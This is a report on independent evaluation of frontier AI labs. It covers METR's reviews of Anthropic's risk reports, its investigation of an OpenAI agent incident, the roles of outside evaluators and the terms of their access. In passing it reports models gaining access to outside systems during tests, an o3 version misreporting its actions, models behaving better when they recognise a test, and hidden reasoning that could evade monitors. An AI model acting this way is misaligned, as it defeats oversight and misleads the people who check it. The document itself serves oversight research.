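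OpenAI could redact any non-public information. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public report, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR said that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to its conclusions, apart from redactions noted in the text. OpenAI published its own technical report the same week, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). METR had not seen that report beforehand and did not check its claims.

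METR's guidance from July, a month earlier, had set a much higher standard. According to The Decoder, it says that a full investigation should establish what happened and then look for the root causes. This includes asking whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR thought that might take weeks or months. The OpenAI investigation excluded both the earlier incidents during training and the company's planned fixes. The investigators could therefore describe in detail what the agents did, but could say much less about how OpenAI came to train such agents.

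Preparing for an outside investigation can also uncover incidents that a company has missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts and in July disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In August, after this announcement, staff preparing transcripts to share with METR came across a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. Somebody might eventually have found the fourth incident without this preparation.

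### Reviewing Anthropic's risk reports

The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. METR had already reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was safe enough before either organization knew about the incident. That review was one of five that METR published on Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. In each, METR assessed a case that Anthropic had made about itself.

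The first, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), covered two earlier models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage was very low but not negligible. It used "sabotage" to mean misaligned actions by a model, such as poisoning the training data of future models, that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Its main reasons were that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

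METR saw an unredacted version of the report, Anthropic's internal review of it and samples of the data behind its alignment tests. It also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions its judgement would depend on, such as that nobody had observed the model deliberately doing badly in a test. To check Anthropic's answers, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen those answers. By publication it had interviewed only one, who said nothing substantially inconsistent with them. METR couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power from earlier models to Opus 4.

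Even so, METR's questions led Anthropic to revise parts of its report. Anthropic first said that training had put only negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure may not have been negligible. This matters because such pressure can teach a model to leave misaligned reasoning out of the text that monitors read. METR's main remaining disagreement was about the same danger, since it thought Opus 4 could in theory be doing "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that it never wrote down and that Anthropic's tests would not reveal. METR considered this unlikely in a model this limited, and agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low.

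In March 2026 METR reviewed the equivalent report on Opus 4.6, again with an unredacted copy and other material from Anthropic. It also used its own time-horizon measurement and early results from unreleased tests. METR again agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but it found several supporting claims weak without more analysis. It suspected that the alignment tests were less sensitive than they looked, because the model might recognise a test and behave better. The tests had also missed some mild cases of misbehaviour.

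METR added that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been public for weeks without a major incident. The January incident doesn't contradict this, because it happened in a company test, not in public use. But it shows that a lack of known incidents can be weak evidence when nobody has searched thoroughly. METR made a similar point in its first review when it recommended that Anthropic put more effort into gathering and documenting incidents and share them with reviewers.

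METR's harshest verdict came in May 2026. Anthropic had argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any of its less capable models, automating research and development in any field, and METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this. Part of the evidence was a survey of Anthropic's staff about their use of the model, which METR thought was weak evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument also had a larger gap, because AI could speed up AI research substantially and dangerously long before it automated the work completely.

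METR had seen some of the non-public evidence behind the section, which included internal tests of AI research ability and monitoring for signs of acceleration. It said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's original report. It agreed because of evidence from after the release of Opus 4.6, including METR's own evaluations and the lack of any public report of the model automating a key field.

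The next two reviews covered different sections of Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report*. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The company argued, among other things, that its models were unlikely to have strong covert abilities and very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment throughout their behaviour. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi wrote that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

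In November METR returned to the risks from automated research, this time with access to the private version of the August report and a large amount of other internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

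*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic publicly described a significant speedup in its research from AI, but put it below a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording may have been accurate, but only someone with the private version could have pointed out how close the figure was to two.

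### Research acceleration at Anthropic

The November review was part of a larger project. Over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR studied whether AI was speeding up the development of better AI at Anthropic. If AI is having this effect, its dangers may grow faster than anyone can build safeguards. METR published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

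METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had accelerated, how much of the acceleration came from AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes METR's summary of what it saw (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, records of spending on AI agents, and staff surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

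Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This range is wider than the one around the benchmark index's estimate of 1.9 because it allows for more than the statistical noise in that index. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. It thought AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, although other causes had probably contributed a lot in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI was mostly assisting human researchers and not yet doing much of the work by itself.

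Anthropic's employees thought AI was helping them much more than that. The Indian Express reported that those using the company's most capable internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what staff had said a few months earlier about Claude Mythos 5. METR found such answers hard to interpret, as it had in May. A twelvefold gain in individual productivity could be compatible with a doubling of the company's progress if people use much of the gain for work they would otherwise have skipped, or if they still have to wait for experiments to run. People may also be bad at estimating how long their work would have taken without AI.

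Adding internal data on the latest unreleased models raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9. With only the public models, thezvi points out, one could argue that Anthropic had made a single jump with Mythos and otherwise progressed at its old rate, but the internal data made that argument hard to sustain. The result is a little more credible because METR's team, he notes, had not expected substantial acceleration. He adds that Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

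METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, so it saw a significant risk that progress would speed up further. But it was not confident about this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. After reading her colleagues' report and Anthropic's safety policy, Cotra went further, writing that the company seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

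Outsiders can check very little of this. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and METR states that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but outsiders cannot judge whether the redactions were necessary without reading the redacted material. Even the full report might not settle the matter, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and METR's own team did not entirely agree about what it meant.

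## How many organisations do this work, and what does each cover?

The size of the field depends mostly on which conditions an evaluator must meet. Freedman puts the whole field at a few dozen evaluators worldwide. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members decide which evaluators get access, thinks that few outside organisations can do assessments that are rigorous, secure and suited to their purpose. Few organisations other than METR could have got the access it needed for its study of research acceleration at Anthropic.

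### From fifteen organisations to one

Fifteen organisations come up repeatedly in accounts of frontier AI evaluation up to late November 2026. Seven began as nonprofits: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, Redwood Research, SecureBio, Epoch AI and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Five are companies: Irregular, Vals AI, Scale AI, Goodfire and Accenture, which works through its AI business, Faculty. The other three are public bodies: Britain's AI Security Institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the American standards agency NIST, and the European Commission's AI Office.

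Twelve of the fifteen look for severe risks in frontier models, such as help with weapons, serious cyberattacks or loss of control. Of the other three, Vals AI builds benchmarks for work in particular industries (CNBC, 2026). Epoch AI mainly measures general ability, and its best-known benchmark, FrontierMath, consists of very hard mathematics problems. AVERI studies how auditors should work and does not test models itself. Two of the twelve are borderline cases. Scale AI has published tests of how models respond to dangerous requests, but most of its business is selling training data to developers. Goodfire studies what happens inside a model as it works, which might reveal dangerous tendencies, but it does not specialise in any one danger.

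Ten of the twelve have had access to non-public models or information, or had signed up for it by November 2026. The exceptions are Scale AI and the EU AI Office, neither of which appears to have published a test of an unreleased frontier model. The list was shorter a year earlier. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), a collection of companies' answers about their safety practices, OpenAI named the American and British institutes, METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs (now Irregular), and said that outside assessors had received early versions of its o3 model. Transluce also published an investigation of a pre-release version of o3 that year.

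Eight of the ten have published their own conclusions from this kind of access. Goodfire and Faculty haven't yet, because their work inside the companies has barely begun. But some evaluators need the developer's permission to publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company reviews and approves what its outside assessors publish. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. Only two private evaluators can clearly publish without the developer's approval: METR at Anthropic, and Apollo under an agreement it signed with OpenAI in November 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI can still ask them for redactions.

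Five of the eight cover loss of control: METR, Apollo, Redwood, Transluce and the British institute. Transluce fits this group least well because it has mostly studied whether models tell the truth and whether companies' tests work well, rather than whether a company could contain its agents. The other three, SecureBio, Irregular and CAISI, concentrate on how people might misuse a model.

METR is the only evaluator with employee-level access, and it has this only at Anthropic. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic said on 15 October 2026 that six METR staff had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. No other evaluator had yet reached the top of Anthropic's three access tiers, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level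 access*.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that their access is "nothing like employee level". The agreements are for short pilots, restrict whom the evaluators can talk to, and give no access to Slack, where staff discuss their work.

The drop from five to one is little evidence of a difference in skill. Anthropic chose METR for its top tier, and it could admit Apollo or Redwood next month. METR's position there is evidence that Anthropic trusts it, and a rival may find that trust hard to earn quickly, but it doesn't show that nobody else could do the work.

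### The main bodies

The table shows where each body stood in late November 2026. It gives figures for funding and staff where a recent one exists.

| Body | Legal form | Funding and staff | Main risk areas | Closest known access | Representative result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit | Donors pledged about $71 million in six months of 2026; under 50 full-time staff | Loss of control, automated AI research | Employee-level at Anthropic | Anthropic's progress had probably doubled in speed |
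| Apollo Research | Public benefit corporation | Investors, some philanthropy | Scheming | Training data and unreleased models at OpenAI | Report on scheming by OpenAI's o1 |
| Transluce | Nonprofit | Donations | Deceptive behaviour, quality of alignment tests | Unreleased models at OpenAI | A pre-release o3 claimed to have done things it had not |
| Redwood Research | Nonprofit | Donations | Monitoring and containing agents | On site at OpenAI | New weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, with METR |
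| SecureBio | Nonprofit | Mostly grants | Biological and chemical weapons | Lowest of Anthropic's three tiers | Virology Capabilities Test |
| Epoch AI | Nonprofit | $22.7 million grant in October 2026; some paid work | General ability | Paid evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI | FrontierMath |
| AVERI | Nonprofit | Donations | None directly | None known | Four levels of assurance for audits |
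| Irregular | For-profit company | Investors and clients | Cyberattacks | Pre-release OpenAI models | Assessment of GPT-5 |
| Vals AI | For-profit company | $40 million round in August 2026; about 30 staff | None; tests industry tasks | None known | Industry benchmarks |
| Scale AI | For-profit company; Meta bought 49% in 2025 | Sells training data | Dangerous requests, general ability | None known | Public leaderboards |
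| Goodfire | For-profit company | Investors | Model internals during training | Researchers inside OpenAI | None yet from OpenAI |
| Accenture with Faculty | Listed company and its AI business | Anthropic pays for this work | Safeguards, unintended behaviour | Staff inside Anthropic, at an early stage | None yet from Anthropic |
| AI Security Institute | Part of a British government department | Public money | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Pre-release models | Led cyber tests in two international exercises |
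| CAISI | Part of NIST, a US government agency | Public money | Cyberattacks, weapons | Pre-release models | Llama 3.1 did far better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili |
| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission | Public money | EU rules for general-purpose AI | None published | Ran cyber tests in July 2025 |

Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor, the charity that housed it, to become a public benefit corporation. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company that commits itself to a public purpose, but press accounts still tend to group Apollo with the nonprofits. Apollo said demand for its work was growing faster than a nonprofit could serve. It raised money from investors and set up a separate team to build monitoring products. To protect its original aims, it reserved one of its three board seats for a director who is independent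 of the company and its funders and may put the mission first. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his AI forecasts, holds that seat.

Some of the nonprofits also do paid work. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists the October grant, from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, alongside projects for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and the EU AI Office. Epoch also lists METR as a collaborator on a software engineering benchmark in 2025. METR takes no payment from companies for its evaluations, though its *Featured Research* acknowledges that Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and others have given it access and free tokens (the units in which companies charge for model use).

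Even METR is small for what people now expect of it. It has received pledges of $71 million, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024, according to CNBC, so money is no longer the obvious limit. Finding people is probably harder. The six METR staff working at Anthropic make up more than a tenth of its full-time workforce, and it has agreed to work inside OpenAI as well.

Accenture has no such shortage of people. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that it was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named, with Faculty leading the work. Accenture already had other business with Anthropic. Faculty's work includes adversarial testing, or trying to defeat a model's safeguards, and checking whether models behave as intended. It's too early to say how well a consulting firm does this.

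### Apollo Research and the British institute

Apollo concentrates on scheming, in which an AI system covertly works against its developer's intentions. METR studies this too, but as part of a wider question about whether a company could lose control. At OpenAI, a team of six from Apollo will spend four months assessing four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo will depart furthest from METR's usual methods in assessing the first claim, for which it will examine training data, records of changes the company made during training, and checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved along the way. Apollo argued in September 2026 that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because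 it arose much earlier in development. Its work still overlaps with METR's own assessment at OpenAI, which will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Apollo is also developing tools that monitor coding agents for bad behaviour, so it may end up selling the kind of safeguards that evaluators assess.

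Britain's AI Security Institute covers dangers that METR leaves to others, especially biological and chemical weapons, where it can draw on secret government knowledge. It also does more work on cyberattacks than METR does. In August, OpenAI (2026) described cyber evaluations run by the institute and another outside partner, some with a model's safeguards lowered to reveal its full ability. Both partners found incidents in which a model's activity went beyond the test's intended limits, so these evaluations now carry some of the risk they are meant to measure. The institute also makes Inspect, a software framework for running evaluations that Apollo adopted in 2024, and tests models jointly with other governments. METR has published no equivalent of these joint tests, and as a private body it would have no natural role in organising them.

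### Which risks have several evaluators

Developers already divide testing among outside evaluators by specialism. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside assessments of long autonomous tasks, scheming and deception, planning biology laboratory work, and cyberattacks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies on safety, ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment partly because it works with a wide variety of outside testers. The next table lists the main evaluators with non-public access in each area.

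| Risk area | Main outside evaluators | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | AI Security Institute, CAISI, Irregular | Several |
| Biological and chemical weapons | SecureBio, AI Security Institute, CAISI | Several, but they share some tests |
| Scheming and other misaligned behaviour | Apollo, METR, AI Security Institute, Transluce | Several |
| Monitoring of agents inside companies | METR, Redwood | Two, with Apollo starting |
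| Incident investigations | METR, Redwood | Two |
| Quality of companies' own alignment tests | Transluce, METR | Two |
| AI speeding up AI research | METR | One |
| Whether a company keeps its safety commitments | METR, at Anthropic | One |

Cyberattack seems to be the area where one evaluator could most easily replace another. Governments and companies have long employed people who break into computer systems, and tests often show clearly whether the model got in.

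Biological risk looks almost as well covered, but much of the evidence comes from one nonprofit, SecureBio. Epoch AI reviewed developers' model cards and found that automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biorisk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* lists SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test as one of the three most common sets. SecureBio also helped to create several of the tests that Anthropic used on Claude Mythos Preview, according to a second-hand profile, *SecureBio*. One of them checks whether a model can design DNA fragments that evade screening at gene synthesis companies and can be assembled into a dangerous virus. Deloitte and the contractor Signature Science worked with SecureBio on longer virology tasks. When several companies use one group's test,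 they share that group's blind spots, and adding another evaluator who runs the same test doesn't help much.

In its newer role, SecureBio reviews Anthropic's risk reports, much as METR does. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August 2026 report, and has already published a pilot review of the previous report. METR had reviewed the sections on misalignment and automated research. Together, the two nonprofits do much of the outside checking of Anthropic's main argument about risk, with little overlap.

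Areas with two evaluators get less independent checking than two separate teams would provide, because METR and Redwood often work as one team. They investigated the Hugging Face attack together, and one employee from each tested OpenAI's internal monitoring, according to METR. This shared work is good reason to think Redwood could take over some of METR's work. But if both teams share a mistaken assumption about how agents misbehave, readers have no third team to compare them with.

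Transluce will look for gaps and flaws in the tests that OpenAI runs on its models after training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This could be more useful than more tests by outsiders, because OpenAI runs its own tests far more often than outsiders can. The first engagement lasts only six weeks, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will analyse how models work internally during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Zvi thinks this closely resembles contract work, which seems fair, though Goodfire also plans to publish some of what it learns.

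No other outsider has done anything like METR's study of research acceleration at Anthropic. Epoch AI also tracks progress, but it uses public models. None of OpenAI's four agreements covers whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, which Zvi considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. METR may do some of this work at Anthropic, since it can publish findings about Anthropic's practices.

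Coverage also varies between developers. Most of the close work described here took place at Anthropic or OpenAI. Google and Meta took part in METR's pilot risk assessment in early 2026, but xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. Those three received failing grades in the Future of Life Institute's summer index. The grades cover much more than outside testing, but they suggest evaluators spend most of their time at companies already relatively willing to be examined.

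### Who designs a test and who runs it

An organisation listed as a contributor to a report may not have been able to produce it alone. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines this by separating two kinds of authority. An organisation has design authority if it decides what to test, what counts as harm and how to score the results. It has infrastructure authority if it controls the resources needed for the test, including computing power, data, money and access to the models.

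Adan and colleagues applied this distinction to twelve African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025. They started from more than 200 sources, and three researchers separately classified each project from public documents before resolving their disagreements. The projects ranged from multilingual safety tests to studies of medical AI.

Masakhane, an African research community, led a benchmark project called Uhura. Its members designed the benchmark and translated questions into six African languages, but they had to test the models through AI companies' online services, partly with free credits from OpenAI. Several of Uhura's co-authors worked for OpenAI. Because the companies could withdraw access, Adan and colleagues rated the project's independence as partial. They gave a higher rating to Sunbird AI in Uganda, which designed its own study of speech recognition and ran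 it on about 20 hours of processor time, using a foundation grant.

In another project, hospitals in five African countries collected fetal ultrasound scans, while researchers in Spain trained the model and did all the analysis. The whole study ran on a single ordinary graphics card, so more computing power alone would not have given the African hospitals a role in the analysis.

Only two of the twelve projects, Sunbird's and a South African study of sentiment in tweets, reached high independence. African teams held both kinds of authority in these two projects. No project with design authority alone rose above partial independence. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this pattern is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. It also depends on their decision to treat a foundation grant as under the evaluator's control but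 a company's credits as only partly so, although grants run out too. The case studies are more persuasive than the overall pattern because they show specific things that teams could not do.

The researchers also looked at three joint tests by the international network of government institutes, to see whether only poorer countries had this problem. In November 2024, the United States, Britain and Singapore led a pilot that tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on three benchmarks. In February 2025, a larger group tested models in ten languages and on cybersecurity. The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks.

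Singapore and Britain helped lead all three exercises and ran models in each. Australia ran models in two, and the United States, Japan, France, South Korea and the EU AI Office each ran them in one. The published reports contain no record of Canada or Kenya running models in any of the exercises.

Kenya's part in the design grew. In February its institute marked and analysed answers in Kiswahili. By July it had built ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, which added risks that mattered locally. Singapore's institute then ran those tasks on its own platform and supplied the scoring guides. France, South Korea and Australia also contributed substantially to the design of the July exercise without leading it, and all three ran models. Unlike Kenya, the EU AI Office ran cyber tests that others had designed.

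The division of work may have affected the quality of the results. In July the automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers between 15% and 41% of the time, depending on the scoring model, and the disagreement was usually highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff were well placed to notice mistakes in Kiswahili, but they did not control the scoring. Adan and colleagues do not claim that this caused the errors. They add that the reports may have left out some participants' work, and that Kenya or Canada may have preferred to specialise. Canada is a rich country, so money can't fully explain how the work was divided.

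The network has ten members, but its joint tests show that this number is a poor measure of how many governments can evaluate frontier AI. Eight members have run models in at least one exercise, and only Britain and Singapore have done so in every one. The main language tests in the first two exercises used models that anyone could download. Testing such models gives an institute useful practice, but doesn't require it to persuade a company to hand over an unreleased one.

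Adan and colleagues plan to apply their framework to evaluators in richer countries. METR would probably do well on design and money, but it depends on companies for access to their models and accepts free tokens from them. Even a well-funded evaluator can lack the equipment for some experiments. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, it trained them further to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make them. OpenAI judged that few outsiders had the infrastructure and expertise to do this on the same scale, so it ran the experiments itself and asked outside experts, including METR, to review its methods and results. Their advice led OpenAI to change its final training process.

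## What access do evaluators get, and who sets the terms?

METR and its peers depend on companies for access, which can range from an ordinary customer account to a desk in the company's office. The kind of access limits what an evaluator can honestly conclude.

### What each kind of access can show

Anyone can test a released model through its public interface, but by then the public already has the model. If the model gives dangerous help, the evaluator has shown that the product is dangerous, but a refusal is much less informative because the company's filters may be hiding what the underlying model can do. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds that companies limit how many requests a customer can send, which may leave too few runs for a statistically reliable result.

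Early checkpoints let evaluators find problems while the developer can still fix them. OpenAI has supported outside testing of checkpoints since GPT-4. The results apply to the version tested, which may differ from the one released to the public, as it did with GPT-4. For o3, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had also given assessors the final launch candidates. Evaluators can also be short of time. Apollo and the British institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. A team can run its existing tests in a week, but it has little chance to design new ones based on the results.

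Access to a model's raw chain of thought helps an evaluator work out why it failed a task. A model that does badly on a hacking task may have been unable to do it, refused, or done badly on purpose. These can look much the same in the final output, but an evaluator can often tell them apart by reading the reasoning. This only works if the model writes down the reasoning that matters, which METR couldn't assume when it reviewed Claude Opus 4.

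Some developers also supply a version of the model without safeguards, often called "helpful-only" or "railfree", that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. Testing it gives a better estimate of what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards. Evaluators can also ask both versions the same questions to estimate how much protection the safeguards provide.

An evaluator needs access to a company's documents and staff to judge the company's argument about risk. METR had this access for its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report. The evaluator can then say whether the company's conclusion follows from its evidence, but still has to trust that the company has handed over the relevant evidence.

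Evaluators with access to live internal systems rely less on the developer's descriptions of them. For example, they can try to get an agent's bad behaviour past the monitoring software. METR did this at Anthropic in March 2026, in what Charnock and colleagues call the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. One person spent three weeks on a subset of the monitoring systems, so the results provide little evidence about the rest.

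More access of one kind doesn't guarantee the others. When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack inside OpenAI, they could read what the agents had done, but they could not directly access the relevant infrastructure data or query the model involved. Without the ability to query it, which ordinary customers have with the models they use, they couldn't run the model again under different conditions to see what had caused the agents' behavior.

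### What is "appropriate" access?

The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires developers who sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. The Code does not specify what this means in practice, though it says this could be "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative processes".

Charnock and colleagues tried to make this concrete in January 2026. They distinguish three kinds of model access. With black-box access, an evaluator sends requests and reads the output, sometimes including the model's reasoning. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. If a question has a short answer, the evaluator can then read off how likely the model is to get it right instead of asking a hundred times and counting the correct answers. White-box access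 lets the evaluator inspect and fine-tune the whole network, and fine-tuning may bring out abilities that prompting misses. They combine the kind of model access with the amount of information the company provides to define three overall access levels, and match each level to a phrase in the Code.

| Level | Model access | Information | Phrase in the Code | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
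| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | "Best practice" | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | "The state of the art" | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | "More innovative" | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

On this reading, "best practice" is the lowest of the three standards, and a company could meet it while telling outsiders very little. Regulators don't have to accept this reading, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the standards may change.

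The levels also describe access to a model better than access to a company. An evaluator with AL3 access could inspect every number in the model and still not know whether anyone reads the alerts from the company's monitoring software.

### From asking for access to bargaining over terms

In 2024 companies made little use of outside evaluators. METR stressed that it had not audited any company, and it tried to correct the impression that it oversaw all the leading companies and would raise the alarm if something went badly wrong. It thought that companies' reluctance to share access and information held back its work more than any lack of capacity or expertise. This was especially true of tasks that would have taken little of METR's time, such as commenting on a draft safety policy or placing one employee inside a company to observe.

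That complaint is now out of date, at least for Anthropic and OpenAI, which have both since let METR staff work inside the company. Four companies also gave METR access to internal models for its risk report in early 2026. The disputes are now mostly about what evaluators may see inside a company and what they may publish afterwards.

No outside body has settled what access evaluators should get or who should set the terms. In September 2026, Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there were no standards for what information embedded evaluators should have or how they should report their findings. Four days later, OpenAI published its own preferences. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) summarises them as four areas to assess and seven principles, one of which is that the company should have time to fix problems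 before the findings are published.

METR made its own proposals on 14 October, asking for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Reuters reported that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, though Anthropic had recently become more open in the negotiations. Companies and evaluators have therefore set the terms so far through private bargaining, in which the company can refuse access and the evaluator can decline to have its name attached to the review.

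### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic announced the result of its talks with METR on 15 October. According to the French technology site Clubic, the company gives six METR staff employee-level access and encourages its own employees to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks.

METR's team cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. The first two restrictions probably don't hinder its work much. The third could matter more, because a model's design affects how much it can reason without writing anything down. In its risk report earlier in the year, METR had relied on design details from companies to rule out long chains of hidden reasoning. Anthropic worries that evaluators may also work for its competitors, but says it will generally try to share architectural information, after internal approval, when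 an assessment really needs it.

Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions, but only in narrow categories that the two sides agreed on in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can object in public as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

METR had already given the public an outside opinion on Anthropic's redactions before this arrangement. Its March 2026 review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 covered all five redactions, four made to protect intellectual property and one for public safety (METR, 2026). METR thought that publishing any of the five passages would have some downside for Anthropic and tell the public little about the risk, though it added a qualification about one. It also noted that one of the passages labelled as intellectual property was only commercially sensitive.

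The right to object to redactions doesn't guarantee that the public will see the evidence. METR's study of research acceleration, for example, was heavily redacted. Details about training and computing power are trade secrets and also the best evidence of how fast a company is progressing, so even if the company can redact only a narrow category of information, it can remove a lot from a report on its progress.

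METR's team accepted binding confidentiality agreements in return for its access, and it works separately from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets but also stops METR from pooling everything its staff know about the company.

Anthropic plans to give newer evaluators less freedom than METR at first, while it checks that they can keep secrets and have the skills and resources for the work. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations with whatever access Anthropic chooses to give, and they need its approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier, though Anthropic says it will consider giving it more access and wider publication rights after its current review. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they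 may challenge publicly. The top tier adds the employee-like access that METR has.

Starting cautiously with a new partner is reasonable. But a favourable report is weaker evidence when the evaluator needs Anthropic's approval to publish, because readers can't know whether it would have approved an unfavourable one.

Anthropic compares embedded evaluation to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against the company. He told Global Security Mag that large banks get teams of resident examiners, who can draw on decades of experience, while six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He argued that they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and would inevitably leave some things unreviewed. His objection is a good reason not to treat METR's presence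 as a guarantee, but it matters less for a study with a narrow question. METR has said its report will describe the limits of its scope and access.

### OpenAI's summer pilot

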